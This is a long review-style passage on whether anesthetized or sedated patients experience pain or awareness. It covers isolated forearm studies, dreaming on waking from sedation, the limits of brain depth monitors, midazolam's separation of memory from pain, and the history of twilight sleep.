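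| Light anesthesia without a blocker | They may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts but do not answer commands, and awareness is very rare | The movement happens, the feedback seems appropriate, and the cortex stays calm |
| Light anesthesia and paralysis, with one forearm free | They answer commands but seldom move otherwise, and few remember anything | The paralysis partly arouses the cortex, and answering a command then supplies a match that stops it from waking further |

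The theory explains both why the patients in the last row respond and why they do not suffer. Because most of the body cannot move, the mismatch is nearly as large as under complete paralysis, and the patient becomes alert enough to understand speech. Obeying the command then provides a release, so the patient does not suffer.

The theory has more trouble explaining why these patients don't use the hand unprompted. Pandit argues that researchers give commands so often that patients have little time for any other movement. This fits studies that tested patients every minute or two, but not the Auckland protocol, which leaves up to 30 minutes between commands during the main part of the operation.

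### What Pandit concedes

Pandit acknowledges that critics could call his theory one of convenience, because he fitted it to known results and it does not lead to a testable prediction. People had known about efference copies for decades, but no one had predicted how forearm patients would behave. But he comes close to making a prediction when he says that forearm patients would probably move now and then if researchers left them alone. Researchers could test this by watching a free hand for an hour without speaking to the patient.

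He also concedes that preparation might explain some of the differences in distress. Volunteers in partial paralysis experiments know what is coming, and forearm patients have agreed to the test and know that someone may ask them to move a hand. A patient who wakes unexpectedly has had no warning. Guillery's claim that movement gives rise to consciousness remains controversial, and Pandit says evidence against the role of efference copies in the brain would undermine his account.

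The theory depends on unparalyzed patients never answering commands, and a Japanese team has since also reported a possible counterexample. They gave 100 adults the sedative remimazolam, a short-acting relative of midazolam, and played them recorded commands before giving any blocker. A 48-year-old woman having breast surgery squeezed once when told to squeeze, and once more when told to squeeze twice if she was in pain. She did not respond to the distractor phrases and remembered nothing afterward. The team called her response partial and ambiguous, and still thinks that paralysis makes responses much more common. Their own result is weak evidence for that, because even if the true rate were 4.6%, they would see one response or none in 100 patients about 5% of the time. The evidence for a difference comes mainly from Pandit's 300 patients.

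### Why a still hand may not mean a calm patient

Researchers told patients in the forearm studies that someone might ask them to move a hand, but didn't ask them to use it to signal that something was wrong. Pandit himself stresses that nobody has ever practiced the technique by waiting for patients to signal spontaneously, and that its whole value lies in the command. The fact that patients moved only when asked therefore doesn't clearly show that they were untroubled.

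Anesthetics may also make it harder to start an action than to carry one out on request. Something similar can happen in akinetic mutism, which can follow frontal lobe damage. Some patients with this condition lie awake and hardly move or speak, although a few will answer if someone addresses them directly. A patient under light anesthesia might be in pain and lack the initiative to do anything about it. Another might try to sit up or shout, fail, and never think to move the one hand that still works. This explanation is hard to test, because patients without initiative and patients without distress would both lie still. Pandit's interpretation has the same problem, since it relies on stillness as a sign that the patient is calm.

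Better evidence comes from what patients do when someone speaks to them. In the study of young adults by Lennertz and colleagues, more patients responded to commands than to nonsense, though the difference was modest. In the 1970s, Tunstall went further and "conversed" with a paralyzed woman through her free hand for a whole operation, though he had kept her largely awake. Pandit thinks that the reassurance and the ability to move probably protected her from trauma, but says nobody should repeat the experiment today.

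The pain signals are the hardest squeezes to interpret in a reassuring way. In the two large studies, nearly half of the responders squeezed again to signal pain. To do this correctly, a patient has to understand a conditional instruction, check for pain, and squeeze only if there is some. The Japanese patient squeezed once, when the right answer was twice for pain and not at all for no pain, so she may have reacted to the word "squeeze" without following the rest. But if all responders did that, nearly all of them would have squeezed at the pain question, and about half did not. Some of those may have become unresponsive again by then, so the signals are not proof of pain, but they are the most direct evidence available, and they suggest that some responders were in pain.

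### What paralysis feels like

Waking up paralyzed may be terrible for a patient even without pain. In the 1940s, anesthesiologists began using curare, a plant poison that paralyzes muscles, and some believed that it also made patients unconscious. A few used it for surgery with only a local anesthetic, or with no anesthetic at all. The patients lay still, which seemed to confirm the belief.

The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* describes how the anesthesiologist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyze him with purified curare to find out how it would affect him. They began giving him the drug at 2:11 p.m. on January 10, 1946. By 2:20 he could not speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he could still feel pain and answer questions correctly by moving. Soon he could no longer breathe by himself, swallow or open his eyes. When his colleagues lifted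 his eyelids he saw double, because his eyes could not move. They put in a breathing tube at 2:45 and began to reverse the drug six minutes later. He and his colleagues published the results in 1947 as *The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine*. Thirty years later, Smith still remembered panic and a feeling of drowning, and said he would have "give[n] anything to be able to take one deep breath".

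Much of Smith's distress came from the lack of air, and a surgical patient on a ventilator is better off in that respect. Later experiments help a little to separate that distress from the effects of paralysis itself. *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) describes the experience of ten anesthesia professionals who agreed to be paralyzed while awake. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a review of such experiments, the volunteers found that one blocker, succinylcholine, made the whole body feel profoundly heavy. Under rocuronium, paralysis felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was still common, and one volunteer expected to die.

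These volunteers knew what was happening, trusted the people around them, and had one forearm free to signal with. If a free hand relieves the tension of paralysis, as Pandit suggests, it did not relieve it enough for them. Unlike patients, they had no anesthetic to blunt their fear, so the comparison is rough. Pandit notes that many studies have used partial paralysis with little distress, but six volunteers withdrew from a recent one because of panic or discomfort.

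A virtual sedative that only cut an emulated mouse's motor output would hide the mouse's experience, and could also make it worse if paralysis is distressing in itself.

### What follows for the patient on the table

If hand squeezes show ordinary connected consciousness, a small but important share of patients have a few bad minutes that nobody hears about. About 2% of patients in the 2017 study signaled pain, as did roughly 5% of the young adults in the later one. When the University of Sydney announced the later results, Lennertz emphasized the overall safety of anesthesia and noted that patients did not remember the experience. That is reassuring about how patients feel afterward, but it isn't evidence about whether the breathing tube hurt.

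If Pandit is right, responders are better off than this suggests. Their awareness would be limited and blunted, and obeying the command might itself keep them from becoming more distressed. But hardly any surgical patients have a cuff on one arm to keep it from being paralyzed. A patient who is just as lightly anesthetized but completely paralyzed gets no command and could not obey one, so nothing resolves the mismatch that is arousing the cortex. On Pandit's account, this patient is at greater risk of distress than the responders in the studies, and no one would know to give more anesthetic.

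People also differ about which of these states they would accept. Bonhomme and colleagues report that people's answers depend largely on whether they would feel pain or remember anything afterward. Patients may therefore care less about whether a responder is conscious than about whether the responder is in pain, which Pandit's scale of hand movements does not measure.

Both sides would deepen the anesthetic when a patient squeezes, but they disagree more about patients who do not. Pandit thinks the technique is most useful when it gets no response, because a patient who neither moves spontaneously nor responds to repeated commands is adequately anesthetized, however little anesthetic they have had. But if anesthetics can remove the initiative to signal before they remove pain, a slightly higher dose might also remove the ability to obey commands. A patient in that state would feel the surgery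 without responding, and detecting their pain would require a measure that does not depend on hand movement.

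## Can a brain monitor detect experience that behavior does not show?

No brain monitor can yet show that an unresponsive person is having no experience. Hospital monitors turn brain signals from the forehead into a number without the patient having to move, and laboratories have more elaborate monitors. But researchers have so far been able to check the readings only against what people do and what they say afterward.

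### Waking people to ask them

Dreams fade quickly, so the best way to learn whether an unresponsive person was dreaming is to wake them and ask at once. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, did this with 39 healthy men aged 20 to 30. Nineteen received propofol and 20 received dexmedetomidine, a sedative whose effects on the brain resemble natural sleep. The men listened to ten recorded sentences, half of which ended in a word that made no sense, and pressed one of two handles to show whether each sentence made sense. The researchers raised the dose in steps until a man did not press either handle for any of the ten sentences. They held the dose there for at least 13 minutes, then called his name and, if necessary, shook his shoulder.

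Twenty-nine of the 39 men woke while still receiving the drug. The men reported some experience in 80% of the interviews for each drug, counting those in which they were sure they had experienced something but could not say what. Only two men, one on each drug, showed signs of having been aware of the room.

*Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (Valli, Radek and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the same volunteers' reports in more detail and found experiences in 53 of 76 interviews (70%). This count includes interviews after a third, deeper period of sedation, some of them more than half an hour after the drug stopped, so forgetting may explain part of the difference. About 18 weeks later, the researchers woke most of the same men from non-REM sleep, which excludes the stage best known for vivid dreams, and found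 experiences in 47 of 73 interviews (64%). This is not significantly different from the 70% found after sedation.

It was harder to judge whether a man had been connected to his surroundings. Of the 53 reports, 47 related to the laboratory in some way. Valli and colleagues counted an experience as awareness only if it included something the man could not have expected. A man who heard the scanner while unresponsive would therefore count as having dreamed about it if he had also heard it beforehand. This rule guards against false positives but probably misses some real perception.

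One objection is that these experiences happen as people enter or leave sedation. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* (2014) raises it against an earlier experiment in which the dose rose gradually, so volunteers might have dreamed while it was still low. Holding the dose constant largely answers this concern. Drug levels in the blood also predicted who would wake but not who would report an experience, which is surprising if only the lightly sedated men were dreaming. Dreams during emergence are harder to rule out, because a dream could begin in the seconds between the call and the reply. The ten men who did not wake had higher drug levels, so the 80% applies to a lighter state than theirs.

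*A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* (Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues, 2025) used somewhat deeper sedation. The team gave 20 volunteers propofol until it took a loud call and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle to rouse them, and woke them 52 times in total. They got no usable answer from 23 awakenings, but 24 of the other 29 answers described an experience. Because a groggy person might make something up, the team also asked volunteers to repeat five words and to name the countries of real and invented cities. The volunteers could repeat the words and rarely made up answers.

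In *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants and found that typically 3% to 8% of surgical patients in large clinical trials remembered a dream, compared with 40% to 80% of participants in many laboratory experiments. They think fragile memory explains most of the gap, since hospital patients receive several drugs, wake up in a busy room and are often asked about dreams much later. Deeper anesthesia may also explain some of it. The dreams were mostly pleasant and often about family, friends or vacations, so experience under anesthesia need not involve suffering.

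### Ketamine

Ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical signal, while propofol strengthens an inhibitory one. At anesthetic doses, ketamine can leave a person unresponsive with a very active brain. Sikka and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Simone Sarasso's team made volunteers deeply unresponsive with ketamine, propofol or xenon, six per drug. All six people given ketamine reported dreams when they woke. Nobody given propofol or xenon did, though one person given xenon had a vague impression of something just before waking.

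Ketamine dreams can be vivid and strange, with sensations of floating, distorted time or leaving the body. Many patients like them, but nightmares seem more likely with ketamine than with other drugs. A patient having a nightmare shows little outward sign of it.

Researchers cannot always question people promptly. Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, gave 160 men a placebo or one of four anesthetics, at doses meant to make half the recipients unresponsive. Every two and a half minutes, a recording told the men to press the handles twice. After the drug stopped, the researchers could interview many of the unresponsive men, but none of those who had received S-ketamine, the more potent of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, because they were still too affected by the drug.

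| State | Researchers | People or interviews with an answer | Reported an experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol or dexmedetomidine | Valli and colleagues | 76 | 53 (70%) |
| Non-REM sleep, same men | Valli and colleagues | 73 | 47 (64%) |
| Propofol | Bajwa and colleagues | 29 | 24 (83%) |
| Propofol | Kantonen and colleagues | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Dexmedetomidine | Kantonen and colleagues | 18 | 15 (83%) |
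| Sevoflurane | Kantonen and colleagues | 11 | 5 (45%) |
| Propofol | Sarasso and colleagues | 6 | 0 |
| Xenon | Sarasso and colleagues | 6 | 0 |
| Ketamine | Sarasso and colleagues | 6 | 6 (100%) |

The share of people who reported experiences under propofol alone ranges from none to 83%. Sarasso's volunteers were more deeply unresponsive, Kantonen's team stopped the drug before asking, and Bajwa's team asked during the infusion. Chance also matters with groups this small. No single percentage describes how often people dream on propofol, but the claim that unresponsive people usually experience nothing is hard to defend.

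### Following a command without moving

Dreamers are disconnected from their surroundings. A more worrying possibility is that someone hears and understands what is happening but does not respond, despite not being paralyzed. Huang, Vlisides and colleagues (2018), in *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol*, looked for this using a test devised earlier for brain-injured patients. In 2006, researchers asked a patient diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, showed activity in the same areas as in healthy people doing the same tasks.

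Huang and colleagues gave five healthy volunteers propofol in steps while repeatedly telling them to imagine playing tennis, moving through a familiar place, or squeezing a ball. They also told the volunteers to squeeze a real ball, which showed when each one stopped responding. After one volunteer had stopped squeezing, he still produced the brain activity for imagined tennis and imagined squeezing at the time of the instructions. The activity for imagined navigation came 17 to 24 seconds late. He remembered none of it afterward.

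A brain might react to the word "tennis" without the person trying to imagine playing it. Huang and colleagues reply that in earlier work this activity did not appear when healthy people heard the instructions but did not follow them. They also set a strict statistical threshold, and would expect a result as strong as the participant's tennis response by chance in only about one person in a thousand. So he probably understood the instructions and followed them.

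It is unknown how common this is, because one case among five participants is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. But one case is enough to show that a clear instruction and an unparalyzed body do not guarantee a response. Huang and colleagues suggest that propofol can leave a person unable to form an intention to move but still able to form a mental image. If so, the isolated forearm technique would also miss such a patient. Nobody in this experiment was in pain, so it does not show whether a person in that state can suffer.

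### What a depth monitor computes

Brain scanners are impractical in routine surgery, so anesthesiologists rely on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's faint electrical activity at the scalp. The best-known commercial monitor records the EEG through an adhesive strip on the forehead and converts it into the bispectral index, a number from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). Its software combines several features of the signal, including the ratio of fast to slower activity, how closely waves of different frequencies keep in step, and the share of time the trace is nearly flat. As the dose of propofol or an inhaled vapor rises, the EEG slows and then flattens, so the number falls. Anesthesiologists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

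Researchers validated such indexes against sedation scores, which depend on how people respond to a voice or a shake, and against what people remembered later. According to *Making brain monitoring routine*, the readings fell as sedation deepened but overlapped considerably between levels. No single value marks the point at which a person loses consciousness.

The index can wrongly suggest that someone who is wide awake is anesthetized. In 2015, Schuller and colleagues gave volunteers a neuromuscular blocker without any anesthetic, and the index fell as low as 44, well within the range for surgery. The forehead sensor also picks up electrical activity from muscles, which overlaps in frequency with fast brain activity. When a blocker stops the muscle activity, the index can drop although nothing in the cortex has changed. Awake, paralyzed patients most need the monitor, but their paralysis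 can make them look more deeply anesthetized.

Ian Russell found a similar problem in isolated forearm studies published in 2013. Some patients squeezed on command while the index was in the range that anesthesiologists consider adequate for surgery. The deliberately low doses common in such studies may explain why the patients responded, but the monitor should have shown that the doses were too low.

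With ketamine, the readings err in the other direction. According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, the index may stay high or even rise when an anesthesiologist adds ketamine to propofol or a vapor, because ketamine increases fast activity. The anesthesiologist might then give more of the other drug without needing to. The review treats the high reading as misleading, and it is misleading about whether the patient could respond, but it may be closer to the truth about whether the patient is dreaming.

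The index does not measure pain either. Peng, Karunakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Machines, mathematics, and modules*, report that a painful stimulus raises the index in some patients, lowers it in others and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The raw EEG often changes in recognizable ways, such as a loss of the alpha rhythm (about 8 to 13 cycles per second), but the pattern differs between patients.

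### The case for monitoring anyway

The June 2026 review argues convincingly that anesthesiologists should still monitor the brain routinely. Anesthetics are meant to act on the brain, and heart rate and blood pressure are poor guides to its state. Anesthesiologists who use an EEG index give less anesthetic, and their patients recover a little faster and have less nausea. Older and high-risk patients may also be less likely to become delirious after surgery, though the large trials had conflicting results. The review recommends reading the raw EEG waveform as well as the index, and warns against using the monitor as a yes-or-no detector of awareness.

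The review's comparison with other equipment is less convincing. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, became standard without large trials showing that they save lives. Regulators approve them on technical accuracy, and the review argues that brain monitors face a harder test. But a manufacturer can check an oximeter against a blood sample. Consciousness has no comparable direct measurement, so there is no equivalent figure for the accuracy of a depth monitor.

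One trial found that monitoring reduced awareness in high-risk patients, but later trials did not consistently confirm this. These trials have the same gap, because most of them counted only awareness that patients remembered. A monitor that kept every patient just above the low dose that causes amnesia could do very well in such a trial even if some patients woke and then forgot it.

### Stimulating the brain and measuring the response

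Sarasso's team used a method that does not require the person to understand, move or cooperate. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse that activates a patch of cortex, and EEG electrodes across the scalp record the brain's response for about the next 400 milliseconds. Researchers convert the recording into a grid that shows which areas were active at each moment, then use a compression algorithm to measure how much the grid can shrink. The more varied the pattern, the less it shrinks. The resulting score, called the perturbational complexity index, is high when many areas respond and their responses differ.

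The index can be low for two reasons. Under propofol the response stayed near the coil and died out, while under xenon it spread widely but as the same slow wave everywhere. Under ketamine the response was about as complex as in wakefulness, and the volunteers given ketamine were the ones who reported dreams. The index therefore tracked experience rather than responsiveness, at least in these 18 people. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar fall in complexity in rats given propofol or sevoflurane, measured using electrodes inside the skull. The method can therefore work in animals that cannot report their experiences.

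In the 2015 study, only people who took ketamine dreamed, so the index might have tracked the drug rather than the dreaming. The anesthesia results in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* (2018), which reanalyzes data from the propofol and ketamine experiments, have the same problem.

Bajwa and colleagues avoided it by comparing awakenings with and without dreams under propofol alone. On the scale of the version they used, average complexity fell from about 54 in wakefulness to 22 under sedation. Within sedation, it did not distinguish the two kinds of report. It averaged 21.7 before awakenings with an experience and 27.3 before those without, which is the opposite of the expected direction, but the difference was well within chance. A simpler measure, the complexity of the resting EEG in the last minute before waking, did no better.

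This is weak evidence that the index fails, because only five awakenings produced a clear report of no experience. The recording also covered several minutes and stopped a minute before the volunteers woke, so it may have missed the dream. But the volunteers often reported experiences after readings that researchers usually associate with unconsciousness, so a low reading is poor evidence that someone experienced nothing. *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* (2023) reports a contrary result for dexmedetomidine, in which the complexity of the resting EEG and two related measures differed between people who were awake, dreaming and unconscious.

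The method would also be too slow for an operating room. Bajwa's team delivered up to 300 pulses about two seconds apart, which can take about ten minutes. A patient who wakes when the breathing tube goes in may be aware for only a minute or two.

### Connection or experience?

Scheinin and colleagues questioned and scanned their volunteers. They compared the same men at the same dose before and after waking, which separated the drug's effect from that of the change in state. Waking coincided with more activity in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and in a few connected areas of the cortex. Kantonen and colleagues found lower thalamic activity in unresponsive men under propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, but not under S-ketamine. In both studies, the unresponsive group included men who had dreamed and men who reported nothing. The thalamic difference therefore shows whether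 someone is in touch with the world, but is little help in judging whether they are having an experience.

EEG measures have the same problem. Casey and colleagues, whose work Sikka and colleagues summarize, repeatedly woke volunteers from dexmedetomidine, propofol and natural sleep, and analyzed the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening. In 2024 they tested ten measures that other researchers had proposed as signs of consciousness. Most changed when people lost touch with their surroundings, even if they went on dreaming. The best candidates for detecting experience were how steeply EEG power declines at higher frequencies and how unpredictable the signal is, but both changed with disconnection under at least one drug. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) concludes that none of the measures was specific to experience.

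A reliable monitor of connection would still be valuable in surgery, since a patient must be connected to feel the incision, but it would not rule out a nightmare. Nobody has shown that an emulated animal's dreams under a virtual sedative would be pleasant, so a laboratory that wanted to prevent all distress would also need to know about disconnected experience.

A monitor can only be as good as the cases researchers calibrate it on. If they judge consciousness by behavior, they record every conscious person who did not respond as unconscious. If they judge it by later recall, they make the same mistake with everyone who woke during anesthesia and forgot. Interviews on waking are better, but propofol impairs memory, and some people who reported nothing may have forgotten the experience before they could describe it. More data of the same kind would make the monitor more consistent but would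 not correct these errors.

*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025) calculates the perturbational complexity index for a simulated human brain. The index was lower in simulated anesthesia and sleep than in simulated wakefulness, as it is in people. This is a useful check on the model, but it cannot validate the index as a measure of experience in models, because the simulated brain gives no reports to compare with the index. An emulated mouse would give no reports either, even if the laboratory could read every value inside it.

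## What do memory-blocking drugs do to the experience itself?

Drugs such as midazolam and low-dose propofol let patients talk with the surgical team and then forget it, but may also leave them able to feel pain. The best way to learn what such a drug does to an experience is to ask people while the drug is working. Volunteers who rated a series of electric shocks as they received them found them almost as painful on midazolam as without it.

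### How someone can talk and not remember

Conversation requires very little new long-term memory. A speaker uses working memory to hold the last sentence or two in mind, and can draw on everything learned before taking the drug. Remembering the conversation the next day depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. People with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides can chat sensibly and completely forget the conversation within minutes. Midazolam causes a temporary version of the same problem.

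Midazolam and propofol act on GABA-A receptors, which respond to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal. When GABA binds to a receptor, a pore opens and chloride ions flow into the neuron, making it harder to excite. The drugs strengthen this response. According to *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, drugs of this kind relieve anxiety, sedate and impair memory at low doses, and cause unconsciousness and immobility only at higher ones. At some doses, then, a person is awake but forms few memories.

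Memory probably fails early because storing a signal takes more neural activity than passing it on. When two connected neurons in the hippocampus are strongly active together, the synapse between them strengthens and can stay stronger. Most neuroscientists regard this change, called long-term potentiation, as a basis of memory. A little extra inhibition can keep the neurons' activity too low to trigger it, even though they still fire.

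Experiments on people also suggest that memory fails after perception. In 2006, Lynne Reder and colleagues concluded that midazolam leaves the brain able to form an association but interferes with storing and strengthening it. Robert Veselis and colleagues found in 2009 that midazolam and propofol disrupt conscious memory very soon after a person takes something in. Veselis had earlier compared several drugs at doses that made volunteers equally sleepy. Midazolam and propofol impaired memory but the opioid fentanyl did not, so drowsiness alone does not explain the forgetting.

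Midazolam changes the experience somewhat. It makes people sleepy and relieves anxiety, which is part of what makes a medical procedure unpleasant. *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* describes an experiment in which mild sedation weakened the auditory cortex's response to sound, and another in which sedated children's auditory cortex still responded. A person on midazolam may therefore hear and feel things a little less sharply, but the drug's effect on memory is much larger.

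### Mice without one receptor subunit

The clearest separation of memory from sedation comes from studies of the anesthetic etomidate in mice. Etomidate blocks memory at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. *Structural basis for activation and potentiation in a human α5β3 GABAA receptor* attributes this effect to GABA-A receptors that contain the alpha-5 subunit. GABA-A receptors come in about 25 known combinations of subunits. *Control of contextual memory through interneuronal α5-GABAA receptors* reports that alpha-5 is most concentrated in the hippocampus.

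Researchers tested the idea by giving etomidate to ordinary mice and to mice that lacked the gene for alpha-5:

| Under etomidate | Ordinary mice | Mice without alpha-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term potentiation in the hippocampus | Reduced | Not reduced |
| Learning a maze, and learning to fear a place or sound | Impaired | Not impaired |
| Balance on a turning rod, ability to right themselves, spontaneous movement | Impaired | Impaired to a similar degree |

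Etomidate sedated both kinds of mice about equally, but only the ordinary mice forgot. Suppose an experimenter gives one mouse of each kind the same dose and then a shock to the feet. The next day, the ordinary mouse walks around the chamber as though nothing had happened, and the mouse without alpha-5 freezes in fear. The second mouse's fear makes it hard to believe that the sedative kept the first from feeling the shock, although removing the gene could also have changed how much the shock hurt.

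Later work found that the alpha-5 subunit matters in two kinds of cell. *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia* describes how etomidate made ordinary mice freeze less but had no such effect on mice that lacked alpha-5 in both excitatory pyramidal neurons and inhibitory interneurons.

The evidence suggests that midazolam works differently from etomidate, which binds to a different site on the receptor. Removing alpha-5 did not change the amnesia caused by benzodiazepines, and another subunit, alpha-1, is more likely to be responsible. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* also links alpha-1 to the amnesia caused by diazepam, the drug in Valium, and by the inhaled anesthetic isoflurane. The mouse experiments therefore show that a drug's effects on memory and sedation can be separated, and which receptor makes this possible for one drug. Other drugs may not separate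 the two effects as cleanly.

### Rating shocks on midazolam

*Midazolam and Ketamine Produce Distinct Neural Changes in Memory, Pain, and Fear* (Vogt, Ibinson and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 26 healthy adults aged 18 to 39. Before each session, the researchers turned up an electric current to the volunteer's left index finger until the volunteer rated it 7 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). The volunteer then lay in an fMRI scanner and heard 90 words three times each, pressing a button to show whether each word meant something alive. A one-second shock followed 30 of the words every time they were played.

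In each session, volunteers did this task first while receiving only salt water, and then again on a drug. The drug was midazolam in one session and ketamine in the other, in random order. Eight people did not return for a second session, so 22 volunteers received each drug. Everyone who finished a session received about 90 shocks before the drug and 90 more on it.

The dose of midazolam was low, averaging 1.5 mg. People on either drug stayed responsive, and volunteers failed to press a button on fewer than 2% of trials across the whole experiment. They rated their pain at the end of the salt-water stage and after each of the three rounds on the drug. The next day they heard the old words mixed with an equal number of new ones, and said whether they remembered each word in detail, only found it familiar, or thought it was new.

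| | Midazolam | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain rating before the drug | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Average pain rating after the last round on the drug | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Detailed memory of words the next day (1.78 without a drug) | 0.73 | 1.55 |
| Familiarity of words the next day (0.36 without a drug) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Brain connections that strengthened / weakened | 20 / 8 | 2 / 17 |

The memory scores are values of d′, which measures how well someone tells old words from new ones. It is the z-score for the share of old words the person claims to remember, minus the z-score for the share of new words they wrongly claim to remember. A score of zero means the person cannot tell old words from new. For someone who wrongly claimed to remember 10% of the new words, a score of 1.78 would mean correctly remembering about 69% of the old ones, and a score of 0.73 would mean remembering about 29%.

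Midazolam had a large effect on detailed memory and no significant effect on pain. In 14 of the 22 midazolam sessions, the volunteer's last pain rating was at least as high as the rating before the drug. Ketamine lowered pain by a median of 1.6 points, and its effect on detailed memory was not statistically significant. One volunteer's pain rating fell from 7 to 0 on ketamine.

The ratings may not be fully reliable. The volunteers knew that the researchers had set the current to produce a 7, and several gave a 7 every time, so some may have repeated the number without much thought. They also always received the drug after the salt water, so they had time to get used to the shocks or tired of them. But both problems apply equally to ketamine, whose effect on pain was clear. Midazolam may still have reduced pain modestly, and seven volunteers' ratings did end at least one point lower than before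 the drug.

The scans are harder to interpret than the ratings and are weaker evidence. Midazolam mostly strengthened the correlations between activity in different brain regions, including between the insula, which is active during pain, and the anterior cingulate, which is involved in both pain and fear. Ketamine mostly weakened such correlations. These results don't show that pain continued under midazolam and faded under ketamine, because a correlation between regions does not measure pain, and other studies have found weaker connections under midazolam. When the team compared the brain's responses to the task itself with and without a drug, they found no statistically significant differences.

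The next-day test also covered only the words, not the shocks. The volunteers presumably knew the next day that they had received shocks, if only because half the shocks came before the drug. The experiment shows that a dose of midazolam that weakens memory can leave pain nearly intact, but it doesn't show that anyone forgot the pain.

A simple physical test could not have filled the gap either. Citro, Norton and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric and electrodermal activity data from an experimental paradigm of memory encoding*, ran a similar task without drugs and measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating when a person is alarmed. The shocks reliably produced responses at the time. The next day, the words that had come with shocks produced none, although the volunteers had undoubtedly felt the shocks. *Psychometric and next day electrodermal activity data from an experiment involving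 midazolam* describes next-day testing after the midazolam and ketamine sessions. In those tests, a calm response to the words would be weak evidence that the shocks had not hurt. Other kinds of unconscious trace may last longer.

### Pain that patients show and then forget

Doctors use midazolam for colonoscopies and other uncomfortable procedures, often at higher doses than Vogt's volunteers received and usually with an opioid such as fentanyl. Patients are meant to stay responsive and can groan, flinch or complain, but many later say they slept through the procedure.

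In an often-repeated account, someone who watched colonoscopies estimated that the sedation worked poorly in about a quarter of patients. One patient writhed and screamed through the whole procedure. The doctor declined to give more sedative because an overdose could stop the patient's breathing, and added that the patient would forget anyway. When the drug stopped, the patient turned to the doctor and said, laughing, that it hadn't been bad at all.

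This is an anecdote, and the figure of a quarter is one person's impression. The pain may also be less severe than the screaming suggests, because low doses of midazolam can make people less inhibited, much as alcohol does. But screaming that starts during a painful procedure and stops when it ends is ordinary evidence of pain, which we would readily accept if the same patient had received no midazolam.

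Asking patients afterward how the procedure went is an easy way for a hospital to check its sedation, but it gives almost no protection against pain that patients feel and then forget. A clinic that relied on such answers could halve its use of painkillers, raise the dose of midazolam, and see its ratings improve. Hospitals would get better evidence by asking patients to rate their pain every minute or so during the procedure and comparing those ratings with what they say the next day. The Japanese patient who squeezed under remimazolam offers a comparison of this kind, but that is a single, ambiguous case.

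### Twilight sleep

In the early twentieth century, doctors aimed for this combination in childbirth. Richard von Steinbüchel, an Austrian doctor, suggested in 1902 giving women in labor morphine together with scopolamine, a drug from plants of the nightshade family. Carl Gauss, at Bernhard Krönig's clinic in Freiburg, Germany, turned the idea into a routine and reported on 500 births in 1906. He called the state *Dämmerschlaf*, or twilight sleep.

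Scopolamine blocks receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical signal that the hippocampus needs to form memories. It acts on a different system from midazolam but has a similar effect on memory, and higher doses can cause delirium. Morphine relieves pain, but it also passes to the baby and can slow its breathing, so Gauss usually gave the women morphine only in the first injection and scopolamine alone after that.

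The staff set the dose by testing the woman's memory. An attendant might show her an object and ask about half an hour later whether she had seen it, or ask whether she remembered her last injection. If she remembered, she got more scopolamine. If she did not, the staff considered the dose high enough, even if she was groaning, crying out or thrashing about, as many women did. They kept the room dark and quiet and sometimes plugged the women's ears, because a strong sensation could leave what they called an island of memory.

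American women heard about the method in 1914, when Marguerite Tracy and Constance Leupp described it in *McClure's Magazine*. Mothers who had given birth in Freiburg said they woke to find that the baby had been born, and supporters founded a National Twilight Sleep Association to demand the treatment in American hospitals. The campaign faded after one of its leaders, Charlotte Carmody, died in childbirth in 1915, though her doctors denied that the drugs had caused her death. American hospitals kept using scopolamine in labor for decades, often with padded beds and restraints to stop women from hurting themselves.

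The mothers who praised twilight sleep were sincere, but doctors had adjusted the dose to remove their memory of labor. They would have given the same testimony whether the treatment had relieved all their pain or none of it. Their behavior during labor is better evidence, and it suggests that many were in considerable distress. A delirious person may cry out for reasons other than pain, though, and the first dose of morphine must have helped for a while. Still, the method included no test for pain, so doctors using it could not have known when they were failing to relieve it.

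### Dennett's question

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) imagined a drug he called an amnestic. As Rapaport (2011) summarizes the case, a patient under the drug feels the pain but is paralyzed and so cannot show it, and remembers nothing afterward. To the surgeon, and to the patient the next day, the drug would look like a perfect anesthetic. Dennett asked whether all general anesthesia might work this way, which raises the question of how anyone knows that real anesthetics do more.

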